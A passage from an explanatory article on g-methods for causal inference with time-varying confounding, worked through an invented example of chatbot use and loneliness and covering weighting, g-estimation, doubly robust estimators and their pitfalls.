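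An unrecorded cause of loneliness introduces a further bias. Suppose that half of the users are going through a hard time, such as a divorce, and that the coin toss splits them evenly between heavy and light use. A hard time raises the chance of being lonely after month 1 from 35% to 65% for heavy users and from 5% to 35% for light users, so the overall shares who are lonely are still 50% and 20%. A hard time also adds 20 points to the final score, which raises both averages by 10 points, to 52 and 44, so the true effect is still 8.

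Light users seldom become lonely without some other cause, so 87.5% of the lonely light users in month 1 are having a hard time, compared with 65% of the lonely heavy users. Among lonely people, the always-heavy group now averages 65 and the never-heavy group 67.5, so heavy use appears to reduce loneliness by 2.5 points even though it increases it. This is the same collider bias that made early use look protective in Nora's year. Among people who weren't lonely, heavy use appears to add 0.9 points, which is also too low.

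### The g-formula

The g-formula also starts by comparing people with the same history. It then averages their scores using the share of lonely people that month-1 use would produce. For two periods, the formula is

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ E[Y | A₁ = a₁, L₁ = l, A₂ = a₂] × P(L₁ = l | A₁ = a₁)

where A₁ and A₂ are use in the two months, L₁ is loneliness after month 1, and the sum runs over its two values, lonely and not lonely. Heavy use in both months gives 52 × 0.5 + 32 × 0.5 = 42. Light use in both gives 50 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.8 = 34, so the difference is 8.

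The two wrong answers used the same four scores as the g-formula but weighted them by the wrong proportions of lonely people. In the raw comparison, 73% of one group and 7% of the other were lonely. The comparison of equally lonely people used the same proportion for both groups. The g-formula uses 50% and 20%.

It also gives the right answer when half of the users are having a hard time. The always-heavy average is then 65 × 0.5 + 39 × 0.5 = 52, and the never-heavy average is 67.5 × 0.2 + 38.1 × 0.8 = 44. This works because a hard time affects month-2 use only by making people lonely, and the researcher recorded loneliness. If people having a hard time also turned to the chatbot for some other reason, exchangeability would fail and the answer would be wrong.

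For k periods, with L₀ standing for everything on record at the start, the formula becomes

E[Y(a₁, …, aₖ)] = Σ E[Y | l₀, …, lₖ₋₁, a₁, …, aₖ] × Π P(lⱼ | l₀, …, lⱼ₋₁, a₁, …, aⱼ)

The sum runs over every possible history of the confounders, and the product runs from j = 0 to k − 1. Ten yes-or-no confounders over twelve months have far more possible histories than there are people, so researchers estimate the probabilities with regression models and then simulate. For Nora's year, a computer would start from each user's January record, set their use to heavy, draw their June loneliness from a model, set their use to heavy again, and predict their December score. It would then repeat this with light use and compare the average December scores.

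*Loneliness and cognitive function in later life* does this with loneliness as the exposure. It compares a simulated "natural course", in which nobody intervenes, with a simulation in which nobody becomes lonely. The natural course also provides a check, because if it doesn't resemble the real data, at least one of the models is wrong. *Disentangling social isolation, loneliness, and later-life cognitive function for older adults* makes this check a separate step before simulating a reduction in social isolation.

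The same approach works for other patterns of use. In the two-month example, a rule might have people use the chatbot heavily in month 1, then cut down in month 2 if they are lonely. Under this rule, lonely people would score 50 and the others 32, for an average of 41, one point less than with heavy use throughout. The *gfoRmula* software package can estimate the effects of rules like this, and of changes relative to what people would otherwise have done, such as cutting 20 minutes from each person's daily use.

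A researcher has to know the order of events to use the g-formula. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) derives separate formulas for different orders of events within each interval. If a June survey asks about both loneliness and chatbot use over the past month, either could have come first, and the right formula depends on which did.

The second Character.AI survey had this problem, since it measured use and wellbeing together. As a check, *Living with AI Companions* replaced use at the second survey with a weighted mix of use at both surveys, to simulate use at some time between them. The association with wellbeing stayed negative. But the mix still includes use from the second survey, so if unhappiness had increased that use, it would have affected the simulated figure too.

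### Inverse probability weighting

Another way to correct the raw comparison is to weight each person by one divided by the probability of the use they chose. In the always-heavy group, lonely people had a 0.8 chance of heavy use in month 2, so each gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The others had a 0.3 chance, so each gets a weight of 1/0.3 = 3.33. The 400 lonely people and the 150 others now count as 500 each. Half of the weighted group is lonely, as it would be if every heavy user in month 1 had continued. The weighted group's average score is 42.

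In the never-heavy group, lonely people had a 0.2 chance of light use, so each gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The others had a 0.7 chance, so each gets a weight of 1/0.7 = 1.43. The 40 lonely people then count as 200 and the 560 others as 800, which gives an average of 34. The difference between the weighted groups is again 8.

In general, the weight is

W = 1 / [P(A₁ | L₀) × P(A₂ | L₀, A₁, L₁)]

where each probability is for the use that the person actually had. The coin toss in month 1 gives everyone the same probability, 0.5. Including it doubles all the weights and doesn't change the averages. Among the weighted users, month-2 use is unrelated to loneliness, as if the researcher had tossed another coin after month 1.

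Weighting requires correct probabilities of use, but not a model of how loneliness develops. If the researcher left loneliness out of the model for month-2 use, everyone in the always-heavy group would get the same weight and the average would still be 46.5.

### Marginal structural models

Over twelve months, many patterns of use would have few people or none. Researchers therefore describe the average potential outcome with a simpler equation, called a marginal structural model. For two months it could be

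E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂

with a₁ and a₂ equal to 1 for heavy use and 0 for light use. "Structural" means that the model describes potential outcomes, and "marginal" means that it averages over loneliness and other changing confounders. Fitting it to the invented data with the weights gives 34 + 6a₁ + 2a₂, so heavy use in both months adds β₁ + β₂ = 8. Fitting the same equation without weights would bring back the confounding.

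For a year of use, the equation might be β₀ + β₁ × (number of heavy months), which would estimate the effect of cumulative dose. This assumes that every heavy month adds the same amount and that timing doesn't matter. Both assumptions could be wrong even if the weights are right. If people who never use a chatbot and people who use it all day both end up lonelier than moderate users, a straight line could show no effect. *The dynamic interplay between loneliness and health behaviors from adolescence to midlife* allows for a similar possibility with alcohol, body mass index and exercise by fitting flexible curves, which can show harm at both very high and very low levels.

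Weights can vary a lot even when there is little confounding to correct. Suppose that 90% of people keep the same level of use from one month to the next, whatever else is happening in their lives. Someone who switches once gets a weight nine times that of someone who never switches, although nothing needs correcting. Stabilised weights avoid this by putting the probability given past use alone on top of the fraction. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) writes them out for two periods. In the notation used here, they are

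SW = [P(A₁) / P(A₁ | L₀)] × [P(A₂ | A₁) / P(A₂ | L₀, A₁, L₁)]

The stabilised weights are 1 for everyone in the 90% example. In the two-month example, 55% of the heavy users in month 1 were heavy users again in month 2, so the always-heavy weights become 0.55/0.8 = 0.69 and 0.55/0.3 = 1.83. The never-heavy weights become 3 and 0.86. Stabilising multiplies all the weights in a group by the same number, so the group averages stay at 42 and 34. When a marginal structural model pools many patterns of use, stabilising can make the estimates more precise.

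The numerator can also include characteristics from the start of the study, such as age. *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (2026) explains that the marginal structural model then has to include them too, because the weights no longer correct for them. Loneliness after month 1 can't go in the numerator, because the model would then have to include it, which would bring back the errors of ordinary adjustment.

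### Weights for people who drop out

The same method can adjust for attrition. Suppose half of the people who were lonely after month 1 answer the final survey, compared with 80% of the others. In the always-heavy group, 200 lonely people and 120 others answer. Weighting for use alone turns these into 250 and 400, so lonely people are underrepresented and the group's average is 39.7. The never-heavy average is 32.7, so the estimated effect falls from 8 to 7.

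To correct this, the researcher divides each person's weight by their probability of answering. In the always-heavy group, lonely people get a weight of 1.25/0.5 = 2.5, and the others get 3.33/0.8 = 4.17. The 200 lonely people who answered count as 500 again, as do the 120 others, which restores the group's average to 42. The same correction restores the never-heavy average to 34.

The correction has to include loneliness after month 1, which assistant use in month 1 had already affected. Adjusting only for characteristics from the start of the study wouldn't help, because everyone within each group would get the same correction. Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* about patients who leave a study as their health changes. The researcher has to re-estimate the probability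 of staying in the study at each stage, using the history up to that point.

*Does later chronotype cause poorer adolescent mental health?* combines the two kinds of weight in a real cohort to study how being a night owl affects adolescents. The researchers expected those with worse mental health to drop out more often, so they multiplied each participant's weights for chronotype at two ages by weights for staying in the study over two intervals. The final regression then needed no further adjustment for the covariates.

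These weights still assume that answers are missing at random, given the recorded history.

### G-estimation

G-estimation starts with the last period and works backwards. Among people with the same use in month 1 and the same loneliness after that month, heavy users in month 2 score 2 points higher than light users. The researcher subtracts 2 from the score of everyone who used the chatbot heavily in month 2. In this simple example, each person then has the score they would have had if they had used the chatbot lightly that month.

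The adjusted scores are 50 for everyone who was lonely after month 1 and 30 for everyone else. Half of the heavy users in month 1 were lonely, so they average 40, and a fifth of the light users were lonely, so they average 34. The coin toss makes these two groups comparable, so the 6-point difference is the effect of heavy use in month 1, and the total effect is 2 + 6 = 8 points. This calculation doesn't hold loneliness after month 1 fixed, so it keeps the effect that passes through loneliness.

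More generally, a researcher looks for the number ψ₂ that makes

Y − ψ₂A₂

unrelated to month-2 use among people with the same history. If the researcher subtracts only 1 point, heavy users still score higher than light users. If the researcher subtracts 3, they score lower. Having found ψ₂, the researcher looks for the ψ₁ that makes Y − ψ₂A₂ − ψ₁A₁ unrelated to month-1 use, given what was on record at the start.

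A structural nested mean model describes these separate effects, which are called "blips". In the example, the month-1 blip is the effect of heavy use in month 1 followed by light use, compared with light use in both months. Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2025) point out in *DeepBlip* that researchers can reuse the blips to predict the effect of a new treatment sequence without starting again. For chatbots, blips could also show whether another month of heavy use does more harm to people who have recently become lonely. An ordinary marginal structural model averages over that difference. But if the month-2 blip depends on loneliness, its total contribution depends on how many people became lonely because of their use in month 1, so the researcher can't simply add one number for each month.

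*Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) applies both g-estimation and weighting to a one-time exposure among students. For g-estimation, the researchers tried values of ψ between 0 and 0.50 and obtained an effect of 25.3 percentage points, compared with 27.4 from weighting. This agreement is less informative than a large gap, which would probably have meant that at least one model was wrong, because both methods relied on the same recorded confounders and on a logistic regression for the exposure. A missing confounder could bias both estimates in the same way.

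### Combining the outcome model with the weights

Doubly robust estimators start with predictions from an outcome model, then use weighted prediction errors to correct them. For a given pattern of use, let m₂ be a person's predicted final score given their recorded history up to month 2, and m₁ the prediction from what was on record at the start. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of following the pattern in each month, and let I₁ and I₂ be 1 if the person did follow it and 0 if not. The estimate is the average over everyone of

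m₁ + I₁(m₂ − m₁)/p₁ + I₁I₂(Y − m₂)/(p₁p₂)

Suppose the researcher's outcome model leaves out loneliness and predicts 46.5 for everyone under heavy use. Then m₁ and m₂ are both 46.5, and the second term is zero. If the probabilities are right, the weighted scores of the always-heavy group average 42, so the third term averages 42 − 46.5 = −4.5. The estimate is 46.5 − 4.5 = 42, so the weights have corrected the bad predictions.

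Now suppose the outcome model is right but the researcher wrongly assumes that everyone who was a heavy user in month 1 had the same 0.55 chance of being one again. The predictions m₂ are 52 for lonely people and 32 for the others, and m₁ is 42. The third term is zero because there are no prediction errors to weight. The second term averages zero because half of the heavy users in month 1 were lonely. The estimate is again 42. If both models leave out loneliness, though, the estimate is 46.5, the same as the raw average.

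Zhao and colleagues use an estimator of this kind in their study of adolescent sleep. They obtain the predictions by repeated regression, another way to calculate the g-formula that starts from the final outcome and works backward. In the two-month example, a researcher would first predict everyone's final score under heavy month-2 use, which gives 52 for lonely people and 32 for the others. The researcher would then average those predictions among heavy users in month 1, which gives 42. This method avoids simulating how every confounder develops.

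| Method | What the researcher has to model correctly |
|---|---|
| G-formula by simulation | How each confounder changes given the past, and the final outcome |
| G-formula by repeated regression | The final outcome, then the average prediction at each earlier step |
| Inverse probability weighting | The probability of each person's use at every step |
| Marginal structural model fitted with weights | The same probabilities, and how the average outcome depends on the pattern of use |
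| G-estimation | The effect of each step of use, and the probability of that use |
| Doubly robust estimator | Either all the outcome regressions or all the probabilities of use |

Drop-out weights add the probability of staying in the study to this list. The estimator by Garriga and colleagues requires either correct outcome regressions or correct models of both treatment and staying in the study. A marginal structural model must have the right form even when a doubly robust method is used to fit it. None of the methods in the table can correct for unrecorded confounders.

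### Versions that use machine learning

A researcher with hundreds of survey answers and usage measures can't know in advance which ones matter or whether their effects are linear. Machine learning can search for these relationships, but its predictions contain errors that can bias the estimated effect of assistant use when the predictions are used in a single regression or set of weights.

Doubly robust estimators are less sensitive to small errors of this kind because their bias depends roughly on the product of the errors in the outcome model and the treatment model. If both are 10% off, the bias is on the order of 1%. This property, called Neyman orthogonality, makes flexible algorithms safer for estimating effects.

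Zhao and colleagues combine several algorithms, such as logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting. They divide the data in two, fit the basic models on one half and use the other to decide how to combine them, then swap the halves. This reduces overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its data. In their own simulations, the method was less biased than ordinary marginal structural models, the g-formula and targeted maximum likelihood (an older doubly robust method). They also applied it to the adolescent cohort, and the results indicated that insufficient sleep lowers cognitive performance cumulatively.

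Other researchers have built neural networks for each of the three g-methods. Ma and colleagues list G-Net and the G-transformer for the g-formula and recurrent marginal structural networks for weighting. They present their own DeepBlip as the first neural version of a structural nested mean model. DeepBlip learns all the blips together, because ordinary g-estimation solves for one blip at a time and would require training a separate network for every period. These systems estimate the average effect for people with a particular history rather than for a whole population.

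A neural network that processes histories doesn't necessarily adjust for treatment-confounder feedback. Ma and colleagues argue that two well-known systems, the counterfactual recurrent network and the causal transformer, don't do so properly. Both are trained to learn a summary of a patient's history that looks similar across treatments. According to Ma and colleagues, this balancing was designed to make estimates less variable, not to remove confounding.

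G-methods have been tested mainly on medical data, but *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (2025) applies one to repeat users of an online service. What the service does in one session can affect whether a user clicks on an advertisement in a later one, and the paper combines the g-formula with machine learning to account for this carryover. Chat logs have the same structure, but an outcome such as loneliness is much harder to record than a click.

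### Fifteen years of physical activity

Researchers have used g-methods to estimate the effects of everyday behaviour over much longer periods than any chatbot trial has covered. In *Physical activity across midlife and health-related quality of life in Australian women*, Nguyen, Clare and colleagues (2024) used records of 11,336 women born between 1946 and 1951 who were surveyed about every three years. They estimated how healthy the women would have been in 2019 if all had met the recommendation of at least 150 minutes of activity a week at every survey from 2001 to 2016, and if none ever had. A trial that assigned women to 15 years of exercise or inactivity would be impractical.

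Exercise has the same kind of feedback as chatbot use. A woman's weight may affect whether she exercises, and exercise may then change her weight. Nguyen and colleagues therefore adjusted for weight, depression, stress, illnesses, employment and many other factors as these changed from survey to survey. They used targeted maximum likelihood estimation with machine learning, and statistical weights to account for missed surveys.

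The women's average physical health score, on a scale from 0 to 100, would have been an estimated 46.9 if all of them had always met the guideline and 43.9 if none ever had. The difference was 3.0 points (99.5% interval 1.8 to 4.1), about a third of the standard deviation of their scores at the start. The estimated benefit of starting to meet the guideline at 55 was also 3.0 points (1.2 to 4.8). The effect on mental health was not significant.

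These estimates depend on the women's own reports of their exercise, collected once every three years. The share of missing activity data rose from 16% at the first of the six surveys to 34% at the last.

The researchers also took the confounders for each period from the previous survey, so they weren't adjusting for a consequence of the exercise they were studying. However, a woman might have developed arthritis in 2005, given up exercise because of it, and still had it in 2019. The analysis would adjust her 2007 exercise report only for her health in 2004, so it could attribute some of the damage from arthritis to inactivity.

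G-methods can also estimate the effect of exposure over a single period rather than a sustained pattern. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) applied g-computation (calculating the g-formula) to annual surveys of 1,195 Australian adolescents. They estimated that using social media for more than two hours a day, compared with less than one, led to 6.3 more adolescents per 100 having high depressive symptoms a year later (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9). This is the average effect of one year's level of use on the next year's symptoms, and the researchers appropriately adjusted for use and mental health at the previous survey. Estimating the effect of staying above two hours a day from age 12 to 18 would also require modelling how each year's use affects the years that follow.

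### What studies of AI use have done so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply g-methods to repeated measurements of AI assistant use. In the nearest study, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used US surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 to imitate a randomised trial. They compared adults who used generative AI at least several times a week with those who used it less or not at all, and weighted them in the main analysis. At follow-up, depressive symptoms on a scale from 0 to 27 differed by −0.18 points (95% interval −0.94 to 0.59).

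If the weighting removed the confounding, this result is evidence against a large average effect on depression over several months. The researchers suggested that confounding may explain earlier findings that linked AI use to depression, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*. But Perlis and colleagues classified people by their use at the start, so someone who stopped a week later still counted as a frequent user. The result is therefore closer to the effect of being a frequent user at the start than to the effect of frequent use throughout the period. It would also miss any harm that had happened by the first survey and stayed constant. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people returned for the follow-up. The result also doesn't rule out harm to a small group.

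Other studies have used methods designed for different questions. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) treats adoption as a single event, matching similar social media users and comparing how they change after some of them take up an AI companion. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. Asking ChatGPT questions and seeking its advice were indirectly associated with lower wellbeing through increased loneliness. The analysis treats loneliness as a step between use and wellbeing, but that alone would not correct for treatment-confounder feedback if loneliness also led people to use ChatGPT more.

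AI use can be a time-varying confounder in studies of other treatments. In a trial of therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a patient who is improving might ask a chatbot for reassurance less often, which could help them improve further. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* warns that using an ordinary regression to adjust for AI use during such a trial would bias the estimated effect of the therapy.

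Fresh and Shin's framework for single conversations draws on Robins's work but is theoretical. Folk and Dunn's panel already has much of the data needed for a first application of g-methods to effects over months, since it recorded social chatbot use, loneliness and major life events four times over a year.

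## Where g-methods break down on records of AI use

In the two-month example, hundreds of people followed each pattern of use, and the researcher had recorded everything that mattered. Real records of AI use cover many more periods and leave out much of people's lives.

### Few people keep to one pattern for long

Suppose a person has a 0.8 chance each week of keeping to a pattern, such as using a chatbot every day. The chance of doing so for 26 weeks in a row is 0.8²⁶, or about 1 in 330. For 52 weeks it is about 1 in 110,000, so a company with a million such users would have about nine who kept to the pattern for a year.

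Inverse probability weighting makes the few people who continue daily use for the whole period stand in for everyone else. In an invented example, 10,000 users are lonely for six months and have a 0.9 chance each week of continuing daily use. Another 10,000 are never lonely and have a 0.7 chance. About 646 of the lonely users continue for all 26 weeks, and each gets a weight of about 15. Only about one of the users who are never lonely continues that long, with a weight of more than 10,000, so half of the estimate depends on that person.

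The effective sample size reveals this problem. It is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. Here it is about four, meaning the 647 people provide about as much information as four equally weighted ones. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) used this measure in a medical cohort and found an extreme violation of positivity at ten years of follow-up, which largely remained at five years. The problem eased at three years and one year, but only among people with a reasonable chance of receiving the treatments being compared. Other warning signs are stabilised weights above about 20 and an average stabilised weight that moves away from 1.

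Kim, Kennedy and Naimi (2019), in *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints*, analysed a trial of daily aspirin in 1,228 women that ran for up to 89 weeks. By the end, more than half of the women weren't following their assigned treatment. A standard marginal structural model with a separate effect for each week produced no estimates, even with only ten time points.

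*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) points out that adding covariates may improve control of confounding while making positivity less likely to hold. For example, a researcher who knows which students have an exam on Friday can adjust for it, but if nearly all of those students use the assistant that week, there are hardly any non-users with an exam to compare them with.

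### Truncating the weights

Analysts usually deal with extreme weights by truncating them, for example by lowering every weight above the 99th percentile to the value at that percentile and raising the smallest weights in the same way. In the invented example, this would reduce the one non-lonely user's weight to about 15, so the average would describe almost only lonely people. Truncation also moves the estimate back towards the unweighted comparison, which brings back some of the confounding.

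In *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, Spreafico (2025) simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 patients each. About 90% of patients were certain to receive treatment whenever they were in poor health. The coefficient most closely tied to the treatment's effect on survival had a true value of −1.5.

| Weights | Average estimate | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
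|---|---|---|---|
| Not truncated | −1.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Truncated at the 1st and 99th percentiles | −1.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Truncated at the 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.27 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

Mild truncation reduced the total error, but stronger truncation removed most of the effect while making the estimates look more precise. With real data nobody knows the true value, so researchers should report results at several cut-offs. If the estimate keeps changing as the cut-off tightens, it depends heavily on the few people with large weights.

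### Asking about a smaller change

Another option is to study a shorter period of use, so that more people's records fit the pattern being studied. Loewinger and colleagues use history-restricted marginal structural models, which set treatment only during a recent window and leave everything earlier as it happened. If people have a 0.8 chance of keeping to the pattern each week, 41% keep to it for a four-week window. However, the estimate is then the effect of only the last four weeks of use, averaged over whatever people did before. If most of the harm came from the first six months, people in both groups would already have it, and the comparison would miss it.

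Incremental interventions cover the whole period but change people's use only slightly. They multiply each person's odds of use by a number δ, so a chance of π becomes

δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

*Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017) proposed estimating the effect of changing each person's odds of using a treatment, here the assistant. Halving the odds, for example, lowers an 80% chance of use to 67%. This approach doesn't require positivity, because someone who is certain to use the assistant remains certain to use it, so we don't have to estimate what would happen if they stopped.

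Kim and colleagues show that the gain in precision over estimating "always use" grows almost exponentially with the number of periods. The table shows the results of applying their weights to 10,000 people who each have an 80% chance of using the assistant in any given week.

| Pattern of use | Effective sample size after 26 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use every week | 30 | Less than 1 |
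| Odds of use halved | 650 | 42 |
| Odds of use cut by a fifth | 7,900 | 6,300 |

Even halving the odds of use leaves little information after a year. Cutting them by a fifth leaves plenty, but it only lowers the chance of use from 80% to 76%, which would probably have a much smaller effect.

Modified treatment policies start from what a person would otherwise have done and change it by a rule, such as 20 minutes less use a day. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) notes that a uniform reduction is bound to fail at the bottom of the range, since someone who uses an assistant for ten minutes a day can't cut 20. The rule can leave such people's use unchanged. Díaz, Williams, Morzywołek and colleagues (2026), in *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values*, extended the method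 to delays. They estimated how withholding a higher-risk pain treatment in the first month it would normally be indicated would affect opioid use disorder over 12 months. A similar analysis could estimate the effect of starting a companion app a month later.

A parent or regulator cannot learn from any of these estimates what a year of daily use does compared with no use. Comparing two gradual interventions can also mislead. *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (McClean and Díaz, 2025) discusses interventions that move people towards a target pattern only where their records make it feasible. Each change also affects people's later circumstances and use, so the difference between two such interventions can be nonzero even if both target patterns would give everyone the same outcome.

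McClean and Díaz propose weighting each person's difference in potential outcomes by their chances of following both patterns. This measure is zero if the patterns have the same effect on everyone. But the weights depend on how a person's life would go under both patterns, so no experiment could reproduce the measure. The measure also requires a stronger exchangeability assumption. If people's histories would differ too much between the patterns, the analysis can return zero even when there is an effect.

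### Causes missing from the logs

A cause missing from chat logs, such as a bereavement, an exam or the use of a rival assistant, may be undetectable from the weights or any other part of the data.

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest case, with one period of use, suppose an unrecorded bereavement adds 20 points to a person's final loneliness score. If bereavement is 10 percentage points more common among heavy users than among light users with the same recorded history, it biases the estimated effect of heavy use by 20 × 0.1 = 2 points. To explain all of an 8-point difference, bereavement would have to be 40 percentage points more common among heavy users, which a researcher might reasonably consider implausible.

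Even a modest unrecorded cause can greatly change the weights over many periods. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) limits how much such a cause can change the odds of treatment at each step, then derives the highest and lowest effects compatible with the data. Suppose the limit is a factor of 1.5 and a user's recorded history implies a 0.8 chance of use each week, or odds of 4 to 1. An unrecorded cause could lower the odds to 2.67 to 1, a chance of 0.73. The correct weight for a week of use would then be 1.375 instead of 1.25, or 10% higher. If the cause lasted 26 weeks, the correct weight would be 12 times the estimated weight, and after 52 weeks it would be 142 times. Bounds that allow for such errors may be too wide to be useful, and the paper describes technical difficulties in estimating them.

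Negative controls test an analysis where the true effect must be zero. For example, a researcher could estimate the "effect" of this year's chatbot use on loneliness measured last year, without adjusting for that measurement. Use can't change the past, so any apparent effect must come from confounding or another error. Finding no effect is less informative, because last year's loneliness can't reveal confounding by an illness that began this year.

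### Bursts of online activity

In *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) of the company Scrunch AI used a negative control to study what people do just after a chatbot answers them. They had records of consenting users' page visits, Google searches and AI responses from July to September 2026. Someone planning a trip might open several hotel pages, ask a chatbot which neighbourhood is safest and then run three searches. A standard analysis would attribute those searches to the chatbot's answer, although the person might well have made them anyway.

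The researchers inserted timestamps into the records at moments when the same person had recently been browsing in a similar way but no AI had responded. People searched 4.4 times as much as usual in the half hour after a real response, and 3.6 times as much as usual after an inserted timestamp. So (3.6 − 1)/(4.4 − 1), or 76%, of the apparent effect of AI responses was present even when no AI had responded (95% interval 64% to 88%).

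Comparing users with others who had been similarly active over the previous 30 days didn't help, since the timestamps still reproduced 75%. A before-and-after comparison was wrong in the other direction. It would have suggested that AI responses cut searching by about half, because people tended to ask the chatbot when they were already searching a lot.

The researchers then compared each response with moments when the same person had very similar recent browsing and search activity. The apparent effect fell from 2.87 extra searches an hour to 0.79, and the inserted timestamps reproduced only 7% of it (−34% to 34%). This is encouraging for g-methods, which also adjust for the recent past, but only if the records are detailed enough. The 30-day comparison missed what people were doing in the last half hour, and a monthly survey could similarly miss a bad week that led someone to use a chatbot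 more.

Even the close comparison may be biased. When Iannelli and Ai simulated data with no true effect, matching gave wrong results if the timing of events depended strongly on details it left out. The single check with inserted timestamps that an analyst would normally run couldn't detect this. They also constructed two hypothetical worlds with identical logs, one in which chatbot answers cause extra searches and one in which they don't. An analyst would need something from outside the logs, such as randomisation, to tell the two apart.

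The 76% figure applies to the half hour after an AI response, and only to the 4.5% of responses that followed a spell of browsing. It is not an estimate of the bias in studies that track loneliness over months.

### Histories made of text

G-methods compare people with the same history, but Fresh and Shin point out that the text of one conversation can make a history effectively unique. A year of chats is even less likely to match anyone else's.

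Researchers therefore have to replace the text with a summary, such as a rating of the user's distress. Fresh and Shin acknowledge that this changes the question to one about broadly similar conversations. The summary must also keep everything that affects both later use and the outcome.

Suppose a classifier marks 400 users as distressed. Half have been bereaved, and the other half have had a bad week at work. Of the 200 bereaved users, 80% go on to use the chatbot heavily, and all 200 end with a loneliness score of 60. Of the other 200, 40% become heavy users, and all 200 end with a score of 40. The chatbot has no effect on anyone, but heavy users average 53 and light users 45. The transcripts might have mentioned the bereavements, but the classifier's label does not record them.

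A more detailed summary would reduce this bias, but 20 yes-or-no features already have more than a million combinations. Broad categories make comparable conversations easier to find, but each category then contains a wider mix of people. Even a detailed list of phrases can miss what they mean in context. In one of Fresh and Shin's examples, "I understand your concern" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a series of dismissive replies.

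Researchers can check whether the estimate changes as they add detail to the summary, while watching the effective sample size. They can also read some transcripts from heavy and light users who have the same summary and look for differences the summary missed.

### Models that rule out the right answer

The g-formula can also fail when researchers have recorded every confounder. If AI use affects a time-varying confounder but not the outcome, standard regression models generally can't give the correct answer of zero, a problem called the g-null paradox. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that the probability of falsely finding an effect approaches 1 as a study grows.

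McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021), in *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, show how this happens with two periods. In Nora's terms, suppose that early use, a₁, makes people lonelier in June but that use has no effect on their loneliness in December. Unrecorded grief raises loneliness at both times. A researcher models December loneliness as a straight-line function of June loneliness and use in each period, and the chance of being lonely in June, p(a₁), as an S-shaped logistic curve. The g-formula then gives

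θ₀ + θ₁p(a₁) + θ₂a₂ + θ₃a₁

This should be the same for every amount of use. But June loneliness is a sign of grief, so θ₁ isn't zero, and p(a₁), the chance of being lonely in June, rises with early use. The straight line θ₃a₁ would have to cancel the curve θ₁p(a₁) exactly. Suppose θ₁ is 10 and p(a₁) is 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% for people who use the chatbot for zero, one, two and three hours a day. The curve rises by 3.8 points with the first hour, 3.8 with the second and 1.0 with the third. A straight line falls by the same amount with each hour, so it can't cancel all three rises. If use were only heavy or light, the two terms could cancel, but only if the coefficients happened to match.

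McGrath and colleagues simulated studies of 10,000 people with a true effect of zero. With ten follow-up times and a treatment that varied in amount, the simplest models gave an average effect of 50 points, about half a standard deviation of the outcome, and almost none of the 95% intervals included zero. The most flexible models were off by 14 points, and 73% of their intervals included zero. An error of 14 points, about 0.14 standard deviations, is larger than the estimated drop in loneliness after two weeks without AI assistants. With a yes-or-no treatment, the most flexible models were off by only 1 point.

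Simple models can rule out the right answer whether or not there is a true effect, and the paradox is the case where there is none. McGrath and colleagues recommend avoiding overly simple models and comparing the results with those from weighting or repeated regression, which rely on different models. They warn that using machine learning to estimate the parts of the g-formula, without a doubly robust method, may make things worse.

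### Use recorded wrongly or at uneven times

The set-up in McGrath and colleagues' paper assumes accurate measurements at regular intervals, which records of AI use seldom provide. If each weekly record has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only about 6.5% of 26-week histories will be entirely correct.

A log of zero use is especially doubtful, because the person may have switched to another company's assistant. Suppose heavy use adds 8 points to loneliness scores, but a fifth of the people recorded as non-users are heavy users of a rival product. The apparent effect would shrink to 6.4 points. Errors can also make an effect appear where none exists. If lonely people are more likely to move to a companion app that the first company can't see, people who seem to have stopped using AI will be lonelier, and stopping will look harmful. Tracking all assistants on some participants' devices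 would show how common these errors are.

Logs also record a person's state only when they use the assistant. If Nora doesn't open the chatbot for three weeks, its log contains nothing about how lonely she was, but researchers need those weeks to estimate what happens without it. If she mostly writes on bad evenings, the log will make her seem lonelier than she is. One sign of this problem is that heavy users have many more measurements than light users. The best remedy is to survey everyone on a fixed schedule, including people who have stopped using the assistant. Otherwise, researchers can weight each measurement by the inverse of its chance of being recorded, but this assumes that the reasons some weeks are missing can be found in the logs.

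### Whether a flawed g-method still beats ordinary regression

The main argument for g-methods is that ordinary regression can't handle treatment-confounder feedback, even with perfect records. The choice of method often matters in practice. The review *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* compared estimates from 16 studies before and after adjustment for confounders that treatment had affected. Three estimates changed direction, two moved further from no effect, eight moved closer to it, and three barely changed. The comparison doesn't establish that the estimates after adjustment were right.

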